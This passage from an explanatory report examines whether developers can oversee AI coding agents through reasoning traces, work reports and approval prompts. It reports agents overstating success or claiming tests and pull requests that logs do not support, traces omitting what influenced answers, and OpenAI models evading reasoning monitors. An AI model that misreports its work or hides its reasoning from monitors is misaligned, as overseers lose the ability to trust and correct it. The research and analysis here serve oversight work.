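The third was an instruction, added on 16 April, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Performance fell by 3% in one of Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later. Both the instruction and the earlier shortening of the display were meant to reduce output. But telling a model to write less can change how well it works, whereas hiding text it has already written should not.

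Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted that the faults were in the harness, not in the models. Developers could not easily have told the difference, because either kind of fault makes the model seem to have become worse.

### What the timing shows

The weekly figures in Vanik's analysis help to separate these explanations.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Files read per edit that week |
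|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Logs begin | 21.8 |
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking becomes the default | 5.2 |
| 3 or 4 March | Default effort falls from high to medium | 2.5 |
| 5–12 March | Reasoning disappears from the display | 2.5, then 2.2 |
| 26 March | Bug begins to drop earlier reasoning | 2.0 |
| 16 April | Anthropic adds the instruction to write less | Logs have ended |

Hiding the reasoning cannot have caused most of the fall in the average from 6.6 to 2.0. About four-fifths of that fall had already happened by the period from 13 February to 7 March, when the average was 2.8 and Vanik could still see nearly all the reasoning.

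The three causes in the postmortem don't explain the early fall either, since they all came later. The average had already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 before adaptive thinking was introduced. Adaptive thinking still fits the dates better than those three causes, because the average fell from 5.2 in the week it was introduced to 2.8 the next week. Cherny's five transcripts also suggest a way it could have done harm, though the postmortem doesn't list it as a cause.

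That first drop suggests that the average depends heavily on the work. An agent exploring an old system has to read many files, while one writing new code may need few. Vanik's work changed over these weeks, from one to three simultaneous sessions in February to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The baseline is also weak, because Claude had deleted most of the January logs and the percentages imply only about 1,200 edits up to 12 February, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the next two periods. The logs are good evidence that Claude behaved differently for this user, but they can't show how much of the difference came from Anthropic's changes.

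Hiding the reasoning may still have had a smaller effect. The average fell a little further after 8 March, but the lower effort setting, which had taken effect only days before, could also explain that fall. Hiding the reasoning could also have done harm indirectly, by making it harder for Vanik to see when to step in. Vanik interrupted Claude more often between 8 and 23 March, 5.9 times per 1,000 tool calls compared with 0.9 at the start. Vanik might have made some of those interruptions sooner if the reasoning had been visible, but the logs do not show whether this is so.

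Hiding the reasoning did make the problem harder for users to diagnose. Vanik had to estimate the amount of reasoning from the length of the encrypted text, which had closely tracked the length of the visible text while both were available. He estimated that the typical block of reasoning had shrunk by about two-thirds by late February, before any of it was hidden. He asked Anthropic to report the number of reasoning tokens with each response, as OpenAI's API does. The user in Cherny's example could then have seen from a count of zero that Claude had answered without reasoning, and Anthropic would not have disclosed any of the trace.

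More information would not have guaranteed a quick diagnosis, though. Anthropic could examine its own systems and still took more than a week to find the bug that dropped earlier reasoning. This was partly because a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, including those Anthropic used for testing.

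## Can reasoning traces and agents' reports be believed?

Experiments show that reasoning traces often leave out what led the model to its answer, so even a full trace would often be of limited use to developers. Many developers instead read the agent's own report of its work. Reports from real sessions contain many false or unsupported claims, but developers can check most of these claims against other records.

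### Testing a trace with a hint

A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Nobody can read a model's reasons directly, so researchers plant one and see whether it turns up in the trace. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is D".
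3. Keep the case only if the model now answers D, which suggests that the hint changed its answer.
4. Have a second model judge whether the trace acknowledges relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. If a hint changes 30 out of 100 answers and 21 of those 30 traces acknowledge it, the rate is 21/30, or 70%.

In an earlier test of this kind by Chen and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions and found higher rates, averaging 69.7% over 10,276 changed answers. The rates varied with the kind of hint and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

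| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

A developer who tells an agent "I think the bug is in the cache" is giving it something like the expert's hint. If the agent behaves as these models did, it may look for evidence that the cache is at fault and never mention that it did so because of the developer's guess.

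These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge was more generous. Scoring alone can make a large difference. For the expert's hint, the judge gave a rate of 53.9%, while a second method that relied partly on keywords gave 97.3%. A keyword search counts a trace that mentions the expert and then argues for the same answer on other grounds, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint does not.

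### Information from tools

Coding agents get much of their information from files and command output, and their traces may be less complete about this information. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a person's preferences, such as their political views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When the answer followed the preference, a judge checked whether the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer.

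The traces of all 15 models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, included this decision less often when the preference came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Traces also revealed less when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when it received a summary.

Telling the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. For seven models, the instruction narrowed a related gap in how often they followed a preference without stating the decision, but for four others it widened the gap. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the traces became less complete about preferences in the user's message.

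The questions concerned topics like a county vote on resettling refugees, so the results may not carry over to code. The measure is also strict, because a trace can discuss a preference without stating a decision to follow it. But if coding agents behave similarly, a trace is less likely to show that the agent followed an outdated code comment the developer may not know about than that it followed the same advice in the developer's request.

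Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies publish about their newest commercial models. OpenAI found that its Astra models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though largely in tests that instructed them to do so. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of being tested into words.

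### Useful but incomplete evidence

An incomplete trace can still be informative, because a model uses the text it has written to work out what comes next. It may need those written steps more on harder problems. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They altered one step in a trace that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, altered calculations led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, but in 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic.

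On the easy problems, the model usually reached the right answer whatever the altered step contained, so that step can't have determined the answer. On the harder problems, the step often did determine it. The models were small and, by late 2026, old, and one that had been through reasoning training was less likely to follow the altered step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task, but that a model may also keep "reasoning" long after it has settled on an answer.

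This could explain why traces help some monitors much more than others. Traces helped a great deal in OpenAI's 2025 research on a model that cheated on tests. Finding a way to cheat takes several steps, which a model may need to write down. Leaning towards someone's opinion takes no such steps, and the trace barely helped when Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to detect answers tailored to a preference. It added at most 0.019 to a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection.

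A developer can therefore learn more from what a trace contains than from what it leaves out. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent followed an outdated comment. If the trace includes a decision to follow it, the developer can be nearly sure that the agent did. If the trace doesn't mention the comment, the chance falls by an amount that depends on how often the model's traces mention such influences. At Young's highest rate, 89.9%, the chance falls to about 9% (0.101 ÷ 1.101), but at the lowest, 39.7%, it falls only to about 38% (0.603 ÷ 1.603). The true rates for code may be quite different, and a developer rarely knows them.

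People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword comparison, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers. A developer whose tool hides the trace is in a similar position, with the agent's work report in place of the answer.

### False claims in work reports

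More than a third of the work reports in one sample of real sessions contained a false or unsupported claim. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 500 sessions from the SWE-chat collection and took one suitable report from each session that had one, for a total of 435. One researcher compared the claims with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They labelled a claim unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond what the records established. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

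By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Most individual claims were sound. Yang and colleagues' detection results imply that about a fifth of the claims they could judge were unfaithful, though they don't give the proportion themselves. Inadequate records left some claims unresolved, so the true figures could be higher. "Unfaithful" covers trivial errors as well as serious ones, and it does not imply that the agent meant to deceive.

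Yang and colleagues used a different set of cases to find out what kinds of claim go wrong. They started with episodes from Tang's study in which developers had objected to an agent's account of its work, and kept those in which the agent then conceded or corrected the claim. The records were good enough to classify 339 disputed claims, a few of which fit more than one category.

| Problem | Share of disputed claims | Example |
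|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had pushed the work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new release as healthy, but the check had covered an older one |

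A false claim could enter this set only if a developer noticed a problem and said so, the agent agreed, and the records survived, so the set is not a random sample of false claims. Developers soon notice when a feature that the agent called finished doesn't work. They are less likely to notice a wrong explanation for a fix that works, so overstated success probably makes up less than 69.3% of all false claims. The 37.24% figure avoids this problem because the researchers chose those reports without knowing whether anyone had objected, but it covers only developers who agreed to share logs from public projects.

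Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6). Some of this effort went into finishing or repairing the work, which would have been necessary even if the report had been accurate. A false report can still add to the effort, because the developer may build on the work before discovering that it is incomplete.

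### The missing database tables

An agent's report can be wrong even when the agent did real work, as in one case from Yang and colleagues. A developer's server was failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, then reported that the tables would exist before other parts of the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors.

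When challenged, the agent re-examined the routine and found that it threw away every SQL statement (a command to a database). The routine handled the statements in chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment, along with the commands in it. For example, a chunk might start with the comment "checkpoint table" and continue with the command to create that table. Every chunk began with a comment, so the routine created nothing.

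| Evidence | What it would show | Would it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Work report | The tables will exist in time | No |
| Diff | New calls to create the tables | Only if the reviewer also compared the routine with the SQL it processes |
| Test that the routine finishes without an error | Probably a pass, since skipping every command need not cause an error | No |
| Test that starts the server with an empty database | Missing-table errors | Yes, but not the cause |

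The last test is the most useful because it checks the result the developer wanted. A reviewer who read only the diff would see sensible, well-placed calls, and so might find the report more convincing.

The reasoning trace might not have helped either. If the model had assumed that the routine worked, even a perfectly faithful trace would have contained the same mistake, because faithfulness means only that the trace accurately shows how the model reached its conclusion.

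### What reports leave out

A report can also mislead by leaving things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what agents planned, did and reported in SWE-chat's 5,851 sessions. They used a model to extract the plans and claims from the agents' text, then sorted planned, actual and reported actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. On average, a report mentioned only 9.4% of the agent's actions.

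That figure sounds worse than it is. The method matched each claim to at most one action, and a typical session had 59 actions and four claims, so a typical report could cover no more than about 7% of the actions. Even a claim such as "updated 12 files" would count as one action. Nor does a report need to list every file the agent opened. A separate test has similar limits. In that test, a model that saw only the report tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log and scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is perfect.

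Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then measured whether each report was closer to the plan or the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads, edits, reads and edits again. It then reports that it read the file, edited it and ran the tests. All three reported steps match the plan in order, but only two match the log. The researchers' index is the share matching the plan minus the share matching the log, here 3/3 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive number means the report is closer to the plan.

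The median index across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). Part of this could come from the method, since a log that lacks the planned types of action will also match fewer claims of those types. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the result.

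Abandoning a plan is often sensible, because an agent learns about the project as it works. Developers were no more likely to later change the code of agents that departed further from their plans. The risk is that a developer who approved a plan reads a report that resembles it and assumes the agent carried out every step. But the index compares only types of action, so it cannot measure how often agents report steps they never took.

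### Checking reports against records

A developer can check an agent's report against the action log, which the harness records separately as the agent works. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, an agent reported that all tests passed, but the log contained only searches through test files. In another, the agent reported creating a pull request, but the log contained no command that would have created one.

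A reasoning trace has no comparable record to check it against. Suppose a trace contains "I will use this library because the project already has it." A developer can check whether the project has the library, but no log records whether that was why the model chose it. To find out, someone would have to run the agent repeatedly with and without the library in the project, as in the hint test. That is practical in an experiment but not for every choice an agent makes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) adds that training rewards traces that lead to correct answers without ensuring that the steps are valid, and that nobody can mechanically check steps written in ordinary language. Reports have the same weakness when they give the agent's reasons.

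Having a model check logs would save time, but results so far are mixed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether logs supported agents' claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of the claims and the human coder accepted 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

Yang and colleagues had more success with FaithDetector, which uses the stronger GPT-6 Astra and a set of checks drawn from their four categories. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims in the report, it caught 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. The same team devised the checks and labelled the claims, so the detector may miss whatever they missed. Some of its errors came from being too strict. For example,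 it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed, even though the command normally creates it.

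## Does seeing the reasoning improve people's judgement?

In experiments outside programming, people who see a model's reasoning tend to accept its answers more often. It is less clear whether they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned developers to judge code with or without a reasoning trace. The evidence comes from hiring decisions, science problems, moral judgements and web searches, plus one experiment on comments that explain code.

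### Hiring decisions

Developers often know things the assistant doesn't, such as an unwritten promise to a customer. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use such knowledge when they can see the AI's reasoning. They had 752 people play hiring managers and predict which candidates a company would hire. A formula set the right answers from ratings of education, experience and personality fit, with personality fit counting most.

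Participants studied ten past decisions, judged 20 candidates by education and experience alone, then judged 20 more with a personality rating added. The researchers told participants that the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had that rating. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again, earning money for correct decisions both times. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while the others saw a brief or an extensive account of its reasoning.

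| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the personality rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained once people had the rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups became more accurate once they had the rating, but those who saw reasoning overrode the AI less often and improved less. The effect was small, but it appeared even though participants had already made their own decisions and knew what the AI lacked.

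The loss of accuracy is probably smaller than it appears in the last row. Reasoning slightly raised accuracy in the first round, when following the AI was usually sensible, so the groups that saw it started from a higher level. For example, if extensive reasoning had raised first-round accuracy by one point, second-round accuracy would have been 2.2 points lower than without reasoning, rather than 3.2.

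The researchers used a model to rewrite the reasoning before participants saw it, so that every line of argument supported the recommendation. A raw trace might have contained doubts and abandoned attempts that made people more cautious. The rewritten text was closer to the reasoning summaries that commercial products show, so the result may apply better to summaries than to full traces.

### Science problems and false trust

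Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did show people raw traces. They asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves, so they had to rely mainly on what they were shown. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. About 25 people saw each of five versions, which ranged from the answer alone to the answer with arguments for and against it.

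Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted.

With the trace, participants accepted 75 of 100 right answers and 54 of 100 wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was therefore 54/129, or 41.9%. With the answer alone, participants accepted 58 of 96 right answers and 52 of 96 wrong ones, so false trust was 52/110, or 47.3%.

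| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

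In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing reasoning traces raised people's acceptance of right answers by 14.6 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them, because persuasion alone should have raised acceptance of both. The paper also concludes that traces increase false trust, but by its own formula, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation.

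The figures don't establish that traces help, either. The paper's significance tests compare each version only with the one giving arguments for and against, so they don't compare the trace with the answer alone. A rough estimate of that difference, treating every judgement as independent, is +7.4 points in correct judgements, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +17. Each version had only about 100 wrong answers, so the experiment could reliably detect only a change of around 20 points or more in how often people accepted them, and could easily have missed a smaller increase.

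False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong, which in this experiment was half the time. Suppose a coding assistant is wrong 10% of the time and people accept its answers at the same rates as in the table. Of 100 answers, people with the trace would accept 67.5 right and 5.4 wrong ones, for a false trust of 7.4%. Without it, they would accept 54.4 right and 5.4 wrong ones, for a false trust of 9.1%. Even accepting every answer would give a false trust of just 10%, so a low figure may mainly mean that the assistant is usually right. False trust also doesn't count right answers that people reject, so it can't replace the two acceptance rates.

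### When a trace is unconvincing

Traces may have improved participants' judgement partly by being unconvincing. After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked whether the trace had helped the participant understand how the AI reached its answer. When participants said it had helped, they had accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they said it had not helped, they had accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct.

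A muddled trace might therefore help a reader notice that the answer is wrong. However, participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called the trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong. If muddled traces do help readers notice wrong answers, a tidy summary could remove that help. Participants judged answers slightly less well with summaries than with full traces, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

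Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for traces. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote that argument after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so it could not have been a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer. People's sense that they understand a model's reasoning is therefore poor evidence that they do.

The value of a trace may also depend on what the reader already knows. Participants who said they knew the answer judged 80.0% of cases correctly when shown the answer alone, but 63.6% when also shown the trace. Among those who said they could not solve the problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. The groups were small and based on self-assessment, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds for code, a trace would help most with unfamiliar technology and could distract developers who already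 know how to check the result.

### Arguments for and against an answer

DeepSeek V3 also wrote the two-sided explanations, with up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. Participants who saw both sides accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, the lowest share of any group, but accepted more right answers than participants who saw no explanation.

The case against an answer did not have to identify a real mistake. For one calculus problem that DeepSeek-R1 had solved correctly, the case against its answer was that someone might forget to halve the result or get a sign wrong. Such warnings could prompt a reader to check those steps, but they could also make the reader doubt a correct answer.

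The evidence for two-sided explanations is weaker than Palod and colleagues suggest. In their regression, people made significantly more correct judgements when shown both sides than when shown the answer alone (*p* = 0.032), but their simpler interval for the same difference runs from −2.6 to +17.0 points, which includes zero. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when shown both sides, but this difference was significant only in comparison with the one-sided argument (*p* = 0.017), not with the answer alone (*p* = 0.156) or the trace (*p* = 0.139).

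Overall, people judged equally well with the trace and with both sides, but they made different mistakes. With both sides, they accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more right ones. Which is better again depends on how F, the harm from an accepted fault, compares with R, the harm from rejecting sound work. Taking the rates in the table at face value, consider 100 suggestions from an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time:

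- With the trace, people accept 5.4 wrong suggestions and reject 22.5 right ones, so the harm is 5.4F + 22.5R.
- With both sides, they accept 4.7 wrong suggestions and reject 29.1 right ones, so the harm is 4.7F + 29.1R.

Two-sided explanations do less harm only if F is more than about nine times R. That could be true of code that handles payments, but probably not of a small internal tool. When half the answers are wrong, as in the experiment, F only has to be slightly larger than R.

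### Missing steps and confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice errors in reasoning when asked to look for them. They showed each of 800 online workers one moral scenario, consisting of an image and a short text, with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some participants saw sound reasoning from GPT-4V. Others saw a version in which the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. The researchers asked every participant whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

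| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Some of these detections were probably guesses, since 15.5% of participants reported an error when the reasoning was sound, and participants didn't have to say what the error was. A missing step raised the share who reported an error by only about 24 percentage points over sound reasoning, while a contradiction raised it by more than 53. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, which would not always be a failure of judgement.

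Participants who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the model almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning. Those who reported an error agreed less and trusted the model much less. Finding the error may have lowered their trust, but people who already disliked the verdict may also have looked harder for a reason to reject it. Similarly, a developer could read a trace more critically when it leads to a design they dislike.

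Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. The share who reported one was 50.4% when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with words such as "definitely" and "obvious". These averages appear to include sound reasoning, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for missing steps, where readers already did worst.

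Asking another model to look for missing steps would not fully solve the problem. Six models that Park and colleagues tested were also worse at detecting omissions than other errors. A prompt specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but also caused false alarms on half of the sound reasoning.

This experiment shows that many readers miss gaps in reasoning even when asked to look for errors. It can't show whether hiding the reasoning would have led to better judgements, because every participant saw reasoning.

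### Long agent logs

Coding agents leave long records of actions mixed with explanations. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check similar records from Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent for several tasks at once and could view its plan, explanations, actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right result. Many participants found the records too long and repetitive, and several had doubts about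 what the agent was doing but chose not to check.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 39% of cases with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. The three displays covered different tasks, so some of the gap may be because errors were easier to spot in some tasks than in others. Still, a series of sensible steps could have reassured people without showing whether the agent had carried them out properly.

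In the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the full log and compared this display with the original. Each participant used each display to check two right answers and two wrong ones.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average confidence (out of 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
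| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small improvement in accuracy came entirely from participants accepting more right answers. They rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. They were more confident when they accepted wrong answers with the new display.

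With so few participants, these results are uncertain. The interval for the increase in confidence when accepting wrong answers only just excludes zero. Participants also found errors about 41 seconds faster with the new display, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Many of them redid the task in a browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

The researchers wrote the new display's notes by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly reported as complete got a green tick. The same weakness would affect software work, because a display built from an agent's inaccurate report of what it did would make a false claim more convincing as well as easier to find.

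### Explanations of code

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment in programming. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if the program doesn't meet a stated condition. The researchers asked 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, whether AI-written assertions correctly described what short functions did. Some assertions came with a comment in ordinary language that was accurate, incomplete, too strict or wrong.

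Participants recognised 73.9% of correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases. More experienced programmers did no better.

Comments did not improve accuracy overall. Participants spent about 20 seconds longer on assertions with accurate comments than on those without comments, but their judgements were not significantly better. Incomplete comments seemed to make judgements worse. Participants were correct in 54.3% of cases with an incomplete comment and 62.7% with no comment, though Kaufman and colleagues treat that comparison as anecdotal. Accuracy was lower with incomplete comments than with accurate ones, a statistically significant difference. Participants were also more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

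One function returned the elements common to two lists, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returned [1]. An incorrect assertion kept the duplicate and compared the function's result with [1, 1], so it would have failed on correct output. Only 10% of participants recognised this assertion as incorrect, although running it on those two lists would have revealed the problem.

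These comments described what an assertion checked, not how the model had arrived at it, so the study did not test reasoning traces. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also old. But the assertions were short and the programmers had nothing else to review, so the difficulty of reading them probably comes more from the task than from the models' age.

### What should carry over to code

Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could not check for themselves, whereas developers can often run the program. If a test fails, a persuasive reasoning trace is unlikely to convince them that the code works, so any tendency to accept wrong answers should be weaker where good tests exist.

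Tests also let developers check individual claims in a trace instead of judging whether the whole argument sounds right. If a trace contains the assumption that a list of orders is never empty, the developer can run the code with an empty list. This works even if the trace doesn't accurately describe how the model chose its design, because the test checks the code.

Zhang (2026) found in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* that reasoning traces for new code mostly deal with choosing and checking an implementation, while those for bug fixes mostly deal with locating the fault and planning the repair. A developer could therefore use the trace to check whether the agent has found the right fault before reading the repair. Across the models, longer traces did not reliably come with more accurate code, so a long trace is no reason to trust the code.

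*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) identifies more specific warning signs. A phrase such as "Probably exact" can mark something the agent was unsure about and never checked, while "tests won't check" can reveal a shortcut. But some faults were in edits the reasoning never mentioned, and others were in edits that contradicted it, so a developer who tested every claim in the trace would still miss some of these faults.

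People's difficulty with omissions should therefore carry over to code, even where tests exist. If an agent's reasoning leaves out the possibility that a password-reset link might expire, its code and tests may leave it out too. All the tests could then pass, and the developer would see a trace, code and tests that agree with each other despite the gap. An independent test written from the requirements would help only if the person writing it thought of expired links.

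The hiring result seems most relevant to decisions that tests can't settle, such as whether a feature suits a particular customer or a design fits the company's plans. Developers know things about these matters that the agent doesn't, and a plausible argument could lead them to give that knowledge too little weight. Unlike the hiring participants, they can tell the agent what it is missing and ask it to try again, which should reduce the harm if they realise that it lacks the information. Chen and colleagues point out that experts might defer less because they trust their own knowledge, or more because the reasoning uses the language of their field.

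False confidence probably carries over too, since it appeared with both web tasks and short pieces of code. It matters most before a developer has run anything, because someone who already feels sure has less reason to write a test. More complex code could make this worse. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites an experiment in which 385 developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A reasoning trace could make such code easier to follow, or it could give the developer more to read.

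Reviewers say they do some of the checking that a persuasive explanation might discourage. In the survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 55.2% of reviewers said that working through critical cases themselves could be sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written pull request, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. Reviewers also gave higher priority to running the code locally when it was AI-written. But these are self-reports, and a reviewer who plans to work through the critical cases may stop early if the model's reasoning seems to cover them.

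A direct experiment would randomly assign developers to see a diff alone, a diff with a summary of the model's reasoning, or a diff with the full reasoning trace. Some patches would contain faults, and only half of the developers in each group would be able to run the code. The experiment would need about 385 judgements of faulty patches in each group being compared to reliably detect a fall in acceptance of those patches from 50% to 40%, and more if each developer judged several. If traces help mainly by showing developers what to test, the benefit should be greatest among those who can run the code. If they mainly make patches more convincing, acceptance of faulty patches should rise most among developers who can't run it.

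## Do approval prompts keep developers in control?

Permission prompts, in which an agent asks for approval before it acts, give the developer a chance to prevent harm that would never appear in a diff, as in the PocketOS deletion. Developers approve nearly all of them, often without looking closely. The evidence suggests that an automated check stops more dangerous commands than people do, but it does not determine what the software should be.

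### What a prompt asks

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The developer can usually refuse, approve the action once, or approve similar actions from then on. Other modes let the agent edit files without asking, or skip almost every prompt.

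To answer an approval prompt well, a developer has to work out what the command will do, whether the task needs it and how bad a mistake would be. The prompt often gives little help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show only a one-line command, while file edits and plans get fuller displays. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but a developer who approves it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

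It is hard to keep reading approval prompts carefully when they appear often. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day, one request is dangerous, and checking each request properly takes 20 seconds. The developer then spends about 33 minutes a day to catch one bad command. That time is well spent if the command would have deleted a customer database, but on most days the developer cannot tell that the reading achieved anything. Approving at once saves time and nearly always turns out fine, so it easily becomes a habit.

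Many people go further and turn the prompts off. Of the 16 AI agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in actual use, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

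### Anthropic's comparison of people and an automated check

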